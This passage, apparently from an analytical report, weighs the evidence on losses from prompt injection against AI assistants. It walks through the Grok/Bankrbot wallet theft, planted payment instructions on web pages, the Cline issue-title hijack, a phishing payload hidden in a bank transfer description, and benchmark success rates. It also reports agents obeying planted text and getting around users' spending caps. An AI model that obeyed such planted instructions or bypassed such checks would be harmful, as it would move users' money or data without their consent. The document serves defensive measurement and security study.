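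Filters complicate the comparison further. Common Crawl collects pages more or less as their owners publish them, whereas a mail provider deletes or quarantines a large amount of mail before the recipient's assistant can read it, so the number of payloads sent could be very different from the number delivered. Attackers can also target people in accounts departments or at companies known to use Copilot, so the average risk across all mailboxes could be tiny while the risk in some offices was considerable.

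A useful count would start with a random sample of mailboxes whose owners use an assistant that reads their mail. Over a fixed period, say a month, the provider would record how many of those mailboxes received at least one message with instructions for an AI:

$$p = \frac{\text{mailboxes that received at least one payload}}{\text{mailboxes examined}}$$

An email provider counting attack attempts would have to exclude its own security tests and emails that researchers sent to themselves, and count hidden text aimed at mail filters separately. It would also need to report how many messages belonged to the same campaign. Searching for a list of phrases would not be enough, because the best payloads look little like commands. People would have to read a sample of the messages that the automatic search did not flag, to estimate how many attacks it had missed.

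The sample would have to be large. If one mailbox in 100,000 received a payload in a given month, the chance of finding none in $n$ mailboxes would be

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

and bringing this down to 5% would take about 300,000 mailboxes. That assumes payloads arrive independently of one another. Real campaigns often hit a whole organisation at once, so the true requirement would be higher.

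University researchers will not get access to that much private mail. An email security company might have enough, but its customers chose to buy protection and may not resemble a small firm like Dana's. Google and Microsoft are in the best position to measure $p$, because each runs both the mailboxes and an assistant that reads them. They could publish $p$ and the number of payloads their assistants opened without revealing anyone's messages.

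## Money and data reported lost

Up to December 2026, no named victim or public record appears to have given a figure for a loss caused by instructions planted in an email, file or calendar invitation that an AI assistant read. This seems true of both consumer assistants and workplace assistants such as Copilot. The closest case is an invoice email, reported by Mascellino, that contained hidden text about a vendor's payment details, but nobody is known to have paid because of it.

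One sum reported in the press, a $247,500 wire transfer redirected with the help of Microsoft's Copilot, comes from a controlled test by Barracuda, which Chadha describes in *Your email knows where your money is*. The testers began inside an employee's mailbox that they had already taken over. Copilot helped them work out who ran the company and draft a phishing email to the chief executive in the employee's style. Once they had the chief executive's mailbox too, they asked Copilot to summarise recent financial mail, found the pending transfer, and wrote to the finance team to change the bank details.

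The testers posed as the mailbox's owner and typed their requests to Copilot themselves, so the test did not involve indirect prompt injection. Nobody lost the $247,500. A thief with the same stolen password could also have searched the mail by hand, though more slowly.

In *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) reports that an agent called Grok Bot accidentally exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, to his colleagues. Ancell traces the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. This setup fault is enough to explain the leak without prompt injection.

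### The theft from Grok's wallet

The best-documented theft by prompt injection took place on 4 May 2026 in public posts on X. It involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot. Bankrbot belongs to Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on behalf of users who send it requests in everyday language.

Grok's X account had a wallet on Bankr, which creates one for every X account that deals with it. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), an X user asked Grok in March 2025 to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Because Grok counted as the token's creator, trading fees went to its wallet, which took in more than $600,000 within a week. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

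CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of the theft.

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a digital collectible that reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer tokens.
2. The attacker then posted a message to Grok on X, reportedly in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it. Its public reply was a clear English instruction to send tokens, and it tagged Bankrbot.
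4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's controller and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer, as BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports.

The attacker never had Grok's password or the wallet's private key. Bankrbot signed a valid transfer on an order from the right account.

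The Base blockchain publicly records the transfer, and Bankrbot announced it on X. Bankr also confirmed that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction". The exact payload is uncertain because someone deleted the attacker's original message, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The claim that it was in Morse code comes from other people's posts at the time, some of which mention further tricks with the text's formatting.

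The Morse code may also matter less than the headlines suggest. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says that it let the attacker get past filters that might have caught an open request for money. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that the same request in plain English would have failed.

### Whether this was indirect injection

The attacker gave Grok instructions directly, so that half of the attack was direct injection. Bankrbot had no contact with the attacker, but read a post by Grok that contained an instruction the attacker had written. Attack of the Fanboy therefore places the theft somewhere between direct and indirect injection.

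The second half doesn't fit the definition of indirect injection very well either, because Bankrbot did not mistake data for a command. It was designed to find commands in public posts, and the one it found came from an account authorized to give it. The problem was that any X user could get that account to write almost anything.

Grok was a confused deputy here, in the sense David C uses for prompt injection generally. It had authority over a wallet, and a stranger who had none used Grok's. Grok's ability to tell instructions from data was secondary. It might have published the decoded message even if it had recognised it as a payment order, because the user had asked for a translation and translations are harmless in most settings.

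An office equivalent of the theft from Grok's wallet would need two agents. Suppose Dana's firm had one assistant that summarised incoming mail and another that paid any invoice marked as approved in those summaries. A stranger could get an invoice paid by sending an email that made the first assistant write "approved" in its summary, even if that assistant had no access to the bank and the second never saw the email. The Grok theft is evidence that such chains can fail in practice, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary mail assistants, most of which don't pass their output to a program that can spend money.

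### How much the attacker kept

The published values of the stolen tokens run from about $150,000 to $200,000, partly because a token's price moves and partly because outlets rounded differently. Most of the money came back. If $V$ is the value taken and $r$ the share returned, the net loss is

$$L = V(1-r)$$

| Value of the tokens | Given by | Net loss if 80% came back | Net loss if 88% came back |
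|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | BeInCrypto | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| $174,570 | CryptoRank | $34,900 | $20,900 |
| $200,000 | AI Incident Database | $40,000 | $24,000 |

The 80% figure comes from 0xDeployer, who had an interest in making the damage look small because his bot had sent the tokens. But a group called the DRB Task Force gives the same figure, even though it disputes Bankr's account of the case. According to BeInCrypto, the group called the case outright theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Their agreement despite the dispute is fairly good evidence for the figure, although both spoke soon after the theft and neither published a full account of the repayments.

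The evidence for the 88% figure is much weaker. It comes from CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, in a machine-written overview of an analysis by SlowMist, a blockchain security company. The overview gives 88% only as the upper end of a range that starts at about 80%. The losses in the table's last column, $18,000 to $24,000, need the same caveat.

Both percentages have another problem, which is that the attacker stole DRB but, according to the overview, returned ether and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Selling 3 billion units of a small token quickly tends to push its price down, so the sale probably raised less than the tokens' listed value. If it raised $150,000 and the attacker returned 80% of that, the $120,000 returned would be only 69% of the listed value of $174,570, a shortfall of nearly $55,000. None of the accounts makes clear which total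 the 80% refers to.

The remaining fifth was still in dispute when these accounts appeared. Some reports called it an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. Bankr said it would discuss the matter with the DRB community. Anyone adding up losses would have to decide whether a payment agreed after a theft still counts as stolen.

The victim is also hard to identify. Grok can't own money in any ordinary sense, and xAI had apparently never claimed the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists the holders of DRB among the allegedly harmed parties, presumably because a large sale lowers the value of their holdings. Such losses would add to the figures in the table, and nobody has published an estimate.

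### An earlier theft by the same route

Bankr had warning of the risk from a similar incident fourteen months earlier. On 7 March 2025, the day the token launched, a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) of its trading fees, according to Peaster. Bankr responded by stopping its bot from answering Grok.

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, but that the rule was missing after Bankr rewrote the agent. The rule was crude but good, since it did not depend on a model recognising a trick. Bankr has since put a stronger block in place. It also pointed owners to a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies on X, and to keys with limited permissions. CryptoSlate argues that limits on the amount and a fixed list of recipients would have reduced the damage whatever Grok wrote. This seems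 right, since a spending limit of $1,000, for example, would have applied regardless of the language of the request.

A Grok exploit in March 2025 is also reported to have taken $330,000, far more than the event Peaster describes. That event involved 4 ETH, worth about $8,000 at that month's price of roughly $2,000 per ether. Peaster's article appeared on 14 March, so a larger theft later that month is possible, but Bankr had already cut Grok off by then, which closed the obvious way in. A theft of that size should have left an identifiable transfer, and without one the figure shouldn't be listed as a loss.

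### AIXBT and the stolen dashboard

AIXBT, an AI bot that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets and has its own wallet, did lose money in the same month, but for a different reason. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* records a transfer of about 55 ETH, worth around $100,000, after someone gained unauthorised access to the bot's control dashboard and entered malicious prompts there.

Lists of prompt injection losses sometimes include the AIXBT theft because the thief used prompts. But by then the thief already had operator access to the dashboard. A model that obeyed its operator perfectly and ignored every stranger would still have sent the money, so no defence against prompt injection would have helped. AIXBT's operators needed better access control on the dashboard, and they changed the keys as part of their response.

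The monitor's summary is machine-written, like its entry on the Grok theft. It mentions the bot's "simulation wallet", which suggests the money wasn't real, but the same entry classifies the event as direct financial harm. Classifying the case depends mainly on the dashboard breach, and a fuller account from the operators would be better evidence of that breach.

### Small payments requested by web pages

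Zscaler, a security company, found a web page that used a more typical form of indirect injection. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site that pretended to offer a Python library. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with an error would find it. Off-screen text contained instructions for any visiting agent to pay a "licence fee" of 0.0012 ETH, along with code for making the payment.

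This is one of the few attempts where an outsider can look for the proceeds, because the page gave the attacker's wallet address. The wallet had received some payments, but none was for 0.0012 ETH, so the page may have earned nothing from agents. The money could have come from the attacker's other schemes or from people.

Zscaler also tested 26 language models on the page in a sealed environment, with a tool for making payments, and four of them paid. A real agent could therefore pay too, but the test agent had unusual freedom to spend. Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker kept the price between $1 and $5 to stay below the limits above which an agent needs its owner's approval. It would take 6,000 payments of $5 to equal the lowest estimate of the loss from the Grok theft, which is $30,000 if 80% was returned. The same attacker had ten code repositories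 tied to similar sites, so the scheme was evidently meant to make money from many small payments.

### Binance's internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, attackers began stealing more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state hacking unit. It could be by far the largest loss in this section if it turns out to have involved prompt injection. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's first report on the theft.

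In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, while trying to get an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they approached a second employee with a fake job. The interviews ended with a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems, and nine days later the attackers used that permission to start the theft.

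The report describes the AI part as "compromised internal AI tooling", as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that Binance did not explain how the attackers used the tool. They might have typed requests to it as the employee whose computer they controlled, which would make the case similar to AIXBT. They might have planted text for it to read while working for a colleague, which would be indirect injection. Or the tool might have had remote access to other machines, in which case its language model may have been irrelevant.

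The published facts indicate that the AI tool helped the attackers move from one machine to the next, and that the money left through Binance's own service for signing transactions. They do not yet show that prompt injection caused the loss. Some coverage overstates the tool's role. The National reports that the attackers used it to gain control of two engineers' wallets, while The Block and Onchain Diary both refer to the engineers' computers.

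The Binance sum is about 36,000 times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet. If a later report supplies the missing explanation, the recorded total could change from tens of thousands of dollars to billions. Anyone who quotes a total should say whether it includes Binance.

The recovery figures also measure different things. Binance says it has replenished 98% of the affected assets, which it did by restoring customers' balances at its own expense. Onchain Diary calls this a balance-sheet repair. About $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted, so the thieves can't move it, but that doesn't return it to Binance. In the Grok case, the attacker reportedly returned money.

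### The Cline release

The compromise of Cline in February 2026 has no reported dollar figure, but it resembles an attack on a mail assistant more closely than the Grok theft does. Cline is an open-source coding agent. Anyone can report a problem with it by opening an "issue" on its public project page, and its developers had set up an AI helper, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort these reports. The helper read issue titles written by strangers, much as a mail assistant reads the newsletters its user receives.

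On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan published an attack on this arrangement. An instruction in an issue's title could make the helper run commands, and an attacker could then try to reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. On 17 February somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, which users hadn't asked for.

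The unauthorised release is certain, because Cline confirmed it and the package was public. The evidence linking it to a planted title comes largely from Khan. He had shown that this route could reach the right kind of credential, and he said that someone else had found his test attack and used it against Cline. The timing is consistent with his account, but conclusive proof would require the helper's logs. Without them, "reported hijack" is a fair description, and the evidence is still stronger than in most cases outside research.

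The version had about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Not every download represents a separate victim, because npm's counts include automated systems that copy or test packages, and one developer may install the same version on several machines. OpenClaw is not malware, but it is an agent with wide access to a computer, and its presence was unwelcome. The attacker could have installed a password-stealing program instead. The harm was mostly the time developers spent checking and cleaning their machines, and nobody appears to have totalled it.

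Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes a similar case from that year, in which malware used AI agents already on its victims' computers to help steal credentials. Those attackers had their own software running on the machine before they used the agent as a search tool, whereas at Cline a line of text reportedly gave the attacker initial access.

### The scale of ordinary email fraud

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier, colleague or boss by email, often from a hijacked account, and gets someone to send money. It works perfectly well without AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about it for 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion. That makes an average of

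$$\frac{\$2.77 \times 10^{9}}{21{,}442} \approx \$129{,}000 \text{ per complaint}$$

The theft from Grok's wallet, before any money came back, was about one and a third times the average loss per complaint. The FBI receives more than 50 such complaints a day.

The FBI's figure shows how much money people already lose to false payment instructions, and so why a criminal might want an assistant to repeat one. It is not an estimate of current or future losses from prompt injection. It could include a few such losses, because someone who paid a false supplier after an assistant gave them the wrong account number would most likely report an ordinary invoice fraud.

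Articles about AI agents often cite general fraud statistics. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, from a company that sells payment protection, cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which business email compromise affected 74% of US organisations in 2025. The same survey found that 76% had experienced actual or attempted payments fraud, which counts an organisation that deleted one false invoice the same as one that lost a million dollars. Neither percentage is specific to AI agents.

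### Why breach-cost surveys don't fill the gap

Another common source is the annual survey of what data breaches cost. IBM publishes the best known, and its 2025 edition gave a worldwide average of $4.44 million per breach. In these surveys, companies that have had a breach report its causes and its costs, including investigation, legal work and lost business. Some surveys now list prompt injection among the types of attack on AI systems. Multiplying the share of companies that chose that answer by the average cost of a breach does not give a reliable estimate of the cost of prompt injection.

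The arithmetic doesn't work, because the average covers breaches of every kind. If injection caused a share $s$ of the breaches, the published average is

$$\bar{C} = (1-s)\,C_{\text{other}} + s\,C_{\text{injection}}$$

and a reader who knows $\bar{C}$ and $s$ still can't find $C_{\text{injection}}$ without also knowing $C_{\text{other}}$. Take an invented survey in which injection caused one breach in a hundred and the other 99 cost $4.44 million each on average. If the injection case cost $30,000, the overall average would be $4.40 million. If it cost $10 million, the average would be $4.50 million. Surveys of this type can easily move by more than that from one year to the next because different companies took part.

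A survey could avoid this problem by publishing the average for the injection cases alone, but that average would still depend on what each company counted as prompt injection. Companies may include an employee who got the company's chatbot to do something silly, a consultant's test, or a payload that a filter caught. A company may also count a breach in which injection was one of several steps, and then report the cost of the whole breach. Binance's AI tool would raise this difficulty, with $6.3 billion on the same form.

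To support a figure for losses, companies answering the questionnaire would have to report what the assistant read, what it did next, and how much money they lost as a result. Without the assistant's logs, few companies could say what it did.

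## The argument that few attacks succeed

The simplest explanation for such a short list of losses is that criminals have hijacked few assistants. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Assistants refuse most of the planted instructions they read.
2. Those that obey often can't move money, or have to ask the user first.
3. Companies fix known flaws before criminals use them.
4. Ordinary fraud pays better for less effort, so few criminals try anything else.

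If all of this is true, losses are scarce because successful hijacks are scarce.

Steve Wilson comes close to endorsing that conclusion. He founded and co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI security and has led its ranking of risks since 2023. Commenting on Gibney's altered summaries in 2026, he told the security company ReversingLabs he had seen no evidence that "this has become a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet". He also said that attackers seem to be experimenting, and that people discuss and sell tools for the purpose in underground communities. Prompt injection is first in his own ranking, so he has no obvious reason to play it down. But he was describing what he had seen, and he gave no count.

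The premises also depend on each other. The number of harmful hijacks in a year is roughly

$$H = N \times s \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of payloads that assistants read, $s$ is the share they obey, and $c$ is the share of those cases in which the assistant has the powers the attacker needs. If assistants read a million payloads and obeyed 0.2% of them, there would be 2,000 hijacks before allowing for $c$. If they read a thousand, there would be two. A low success rate therefore explains the scarcity only if attempts are rare as well, and nobody has published $N$ for email.

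### How often assistants obey

The most detailed public test is a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through planted text. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

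In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake marketing email containing the attacker's text. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also has to hide the attack, so that the user sees nothing odd in the final answer.

The participants had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action they had to trigger, and could see the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

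The concealment rule has the opposite effect, though, because a thief who wants Dana's invoices doesn't much care if the assistant mentions them afterwards. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer also passed the concealment test only 23.7% of the time. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 16%.

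Newer models resist prompt injection better. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection. AI companies now test their models on attacks that worked in earlier rounds. They usually report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

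| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Company that published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's figures come from its safety document for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for Astra are for the model with its safeguards on. The two companies got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they must have used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

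Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. That would put it at roughly 2.0% or below on Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5, but the system card also reports that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

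Astra did even better in OpenAI's internal tests, withstanding 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI trains the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and bases these tests on the same approach. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with, so Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably the better guide to how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

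These are all strong models, and a company that wants cheap email summaries may well use a smaller one. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a marked improvement in one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5. But when Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise web pages, the small ones followed 8% of the crude injections they received as plain text.

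### Where attacks on a mail assistant fail

Microsoft has released the results of LLMail-Inject, a challenge in which people wrote emails to make a mail assistant send specific information to a specific address. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) works out how far each of about 460,000 submissions got.

| Furthest point reached | Share of submissions |
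|---|---|
| Assistant did not retrieve the email | 1.8% |
| A defence detected the email | 49.7% |
| Email passed the defences, but the assistant did not call the tool | 46.8% |
| Assistant called the tool with the wrong content | 0.7% |
| Assistant called the tool with the wrong address | 0.3% |
| Complete success | 0.7% |

The success rate fell from 0.81% in the challenge's first phase to 0.34% in the second. The detector stopped half the emails, and the model did not act on most of the rest. But of the 1.7% of emails that got past the defences and triggered the tool, about two in five did exactly what the attacker wanted. Little remained to stop an attack at that point, so a check on the recipient's address would help there.

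In the challenge, the assistant also retrieved 98% of the emails, so nearly all of them reached the model. Many more of a real attacker's emails would fail to reach it, because the mail filter may delete them or the user may never ask a question that leads the assistant to retrieve them.

### What a 1% rate means

A success rate of 1% sounds safe for any one email. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, however, the chance that at least one works is

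$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Attempts are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the next, which is seldom true of prompt injection. Without independence, an average success rate of 1% can mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Suppose that one assistant in 100 always obeys a certain payload and the other 99 never do. Someone who sends the payload 100 times to an assistant picked at random has a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. If the attacker instead has 100 different wordings and exactly one of them works, trying them all is certain to succeed.

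Published tests fall between these extremes. The last column below shows what the single-attempt rate would lead to if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured over several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Same | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
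| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. In every row, the measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, with attacks succeeding within a few attempts in easy ones and failing in hard ones however many attempts are made.

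The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 is also about nine times its rate in the 2025 competition. Gray Swan measured the higher rate using attacks it rated "very strong", whereas the competition counted every attempt, including participants' clumsy first ones. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the attacks.

Outside a test, an attacker would probably send one payload to many people who use the same assistant. These attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, so most campaigns would get nothing and an occasional one would work on a large share of its targets. Dziemian and colleagues found some support for this when they reran successful attacks. The attacks worked again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. One template, which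 told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to succeed in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Models refuse most injected instructions, especially the crude ones found on web pages. Refusal protects less against an attacker who has found a payload that works and can reuse it until the provider notices.

### Defences around the model

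Many published rates describe a model on its own, whereas products usually add filters and other checks. Anthropic reports that, for its Chrome browser agent, the success rate of an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques fell from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone to 1.4% with improved safeguards. Older safeguards had reduced it only to 7.6%, so adding safeguards does not always lower the rate by much.

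The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 at least one time in 20. Attackers also look for scenarios the testers left out.

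Safeguards helped less in the test of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, where they reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so its resistance depended heavily on the product around it. The argument depends on how often attacks succeed when Copilot or Gemini reads an ordinary person's mail, and none of these results measures that rate.

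### What agents can reach

Some survey evidence supports the premise about limited powers. TechRadar quotes a 2026 Menlo report on what consumers have let AI agents access.

| Type of access | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo is an investor that benefits if agents look popular, so its figures may be too high. It is also unclear from the published quotation whether the percentages refer to all consumers or only to those who use agents. If they refer only to agent users, the share of the whole population is smaller.

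Most people in the survey had not connected an agent to their money, which supports the premise, but the one in five who had are not a negligible number of potential victims. An attacker who enters by email and wants a payment needs someone who has connected an agent to both their email and their money. Based on the survey figures, that group could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of the sample. The true figure is probably towards the top of that range, because people who trust an agent with their bank account are likely to have connected their email too.

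Agents with access to a financial account can also have very different permissions. One that can only read the balance can leak it but can't send money.

### Asking the user first

A confirmation step is supposed to bring the user back in before an agent does anything serious. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested the policy in realistic workplace software, using tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and measured how often the agent did something the user had not wanted.

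| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent won't ask for confirmation if it hasn't detected that it is disclosing something. The tasks were deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe normal use, and OpenAI presents the tasks as a test of the agent's judgement rather than of its response to planted instructions.

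A more basic problem with this kind of policy is that it is text given to the model, and the model's output determines whether the user is asked to confirm. An attacker who can get the model to make a payment may also be able to get it to skip the confirmation. A confirmation enforced by the surrounding software doesn't have this weakness, but it has to appear before the action takes place, and Notion's prompt appeared after the data had already been sent out.

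An experiment by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale shows another way confirmation can fail. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten frontier models tested got around users' own policies and lifted their spending caps when they had access to one-time passwords sent to the user's email. These codes are meant to prove that the account's owner is present and agrees, but a correct code doesn't prove this if the agent can read the mailbox where it arrives.

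The nine-out-of-ten figure counts the models that did this, but doesn't measure how often each one did it. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone has lost money this way. It does undermine the idea that a spending cap is a separate defence from the mailbox, and it makes the overlap between Menlo's 36% and 20% more worrying. Sending the code to a phone the agent can't read would fix this particular weakness.

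### Two cents to a bank customer

In 2026 the security company Blue41 tested the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack that began with a transfer of €0.02. Blue41 put its payload in the description that a sender can add to a transfer.

The customer then asked the assistant to show recent transactions. The assistant fetched them, including the description that contained the planted instructions, and followed those instructions. It displayed a message that looked like the bank asking the customer to confirm their identity. Such a message could mention real transactions because the assistant could see the customer's account.

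The assistant moved no money, and the result was phishing. The attacker would still have needed the customer to fall for the message, which on a narrow reading supports the argument. But customers have good reason to trust a request that appears inside their bank's own app, and a person who enters their login details there may lose far more than an agent with a small spending limit could. As with Dana's summary with the false account number, an assistant that can't make payments can still cause a loss by persuading someone who can.

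Bunq's guardrails were on during the test and caught a crude injection, but they missed a payload written to blend in with normal transaction data. Blue41 and bunq then checked that the bank's fixes had resolved the flaw. The account comes from Blue41, which sells this kind of work, and it gives no success rate. The test was a controlled demonstration, and no customer lost anything.

The premise that assistants have limited powers holds for direct payments but little else. An attacker can leak a file using only the access that mail assistants normally have, and can mislead a user with even less.

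### How quickly flaws close

Companies have a decent record of fixing the flaws researchers report, though Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. The assistants run mostly on the companies' own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once. People put off updating ordinary software for years, which is why someone was still sending the Follina exploit in 2025, three years after Microsoft patched it.

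Cline is the clearest counterexample. Adnan Khan published an attack that worked against the company, and if his account is right, someone used it eight days later, before Cline had fully fixed the flaw. Bankr fixed the weakness behind the first theft from Grok's wallet but lost the fix in a rewrite, and a larger theft followed.

Some weaknesses have no fix in this sense. PromptArmor described Copilot Cowork's leak as a risk of the design, and coding agents are supposed to obey the instructions file in their folder. A company can quickly repair a faulty link filter, but it can't remove an assistant's ability to act on what it reads without losing what people use the assistant for.

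The premise also covers only the flaws that somebody reported. A criminal who found one of them first would have had no reason to tell anyone. Quick fixes are good evidence that flaws don't stay open for long after disclosure, but they aren't evidence of whether anyone exploited those flaws earlier.

### What criminals gain

The claim that ordinary fraud pays better rests on some solid evidence and a good deal of guesswork. Deceiving people by email works well. Business email compromise complaints to the FBI for 2024 reported an average loss of about $129,000 each. Criminals also keep investing in this kind of fraud. The malicious calendar invitations that spread quickly in 2026 used fake sign-in pages and telephone numbers, which target people rather than AI assistants.

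There is little sign that attackers have earned comparable sums from assistants. Zscaler found a web page designed to get agents to make a small payment, but its operator had apparently received no payments of that amount. The theft from Grok's wallet brought in money, but it depended on an unusual arrangement in which anyone on X could get Grok, the wallet's owner, to post.

Everything beyond this is conjecture. No published account shows criminals comparing the two methods and choosing the older one. The FBI's average is also a poor measure of how much fraud earns for the effort, because it leaves out the emails that earned nothing. A fair comparison would need the return per hour or per message for both kinds of attack, and nobody has those figures.

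The "less effort" claim is also doubtful. Attacking a well-defended assistant takes skill and repeated trials, as Radware found with Deep Research, but skilled people will produce such attacks quite cheaply. Gray Swan's competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. This isn't a market price, because participants may have cared more about reputation or practice than money, but it gives little reason to think criminals couldn't afford such attacks. Once someone has written a good payload, others can copy it.

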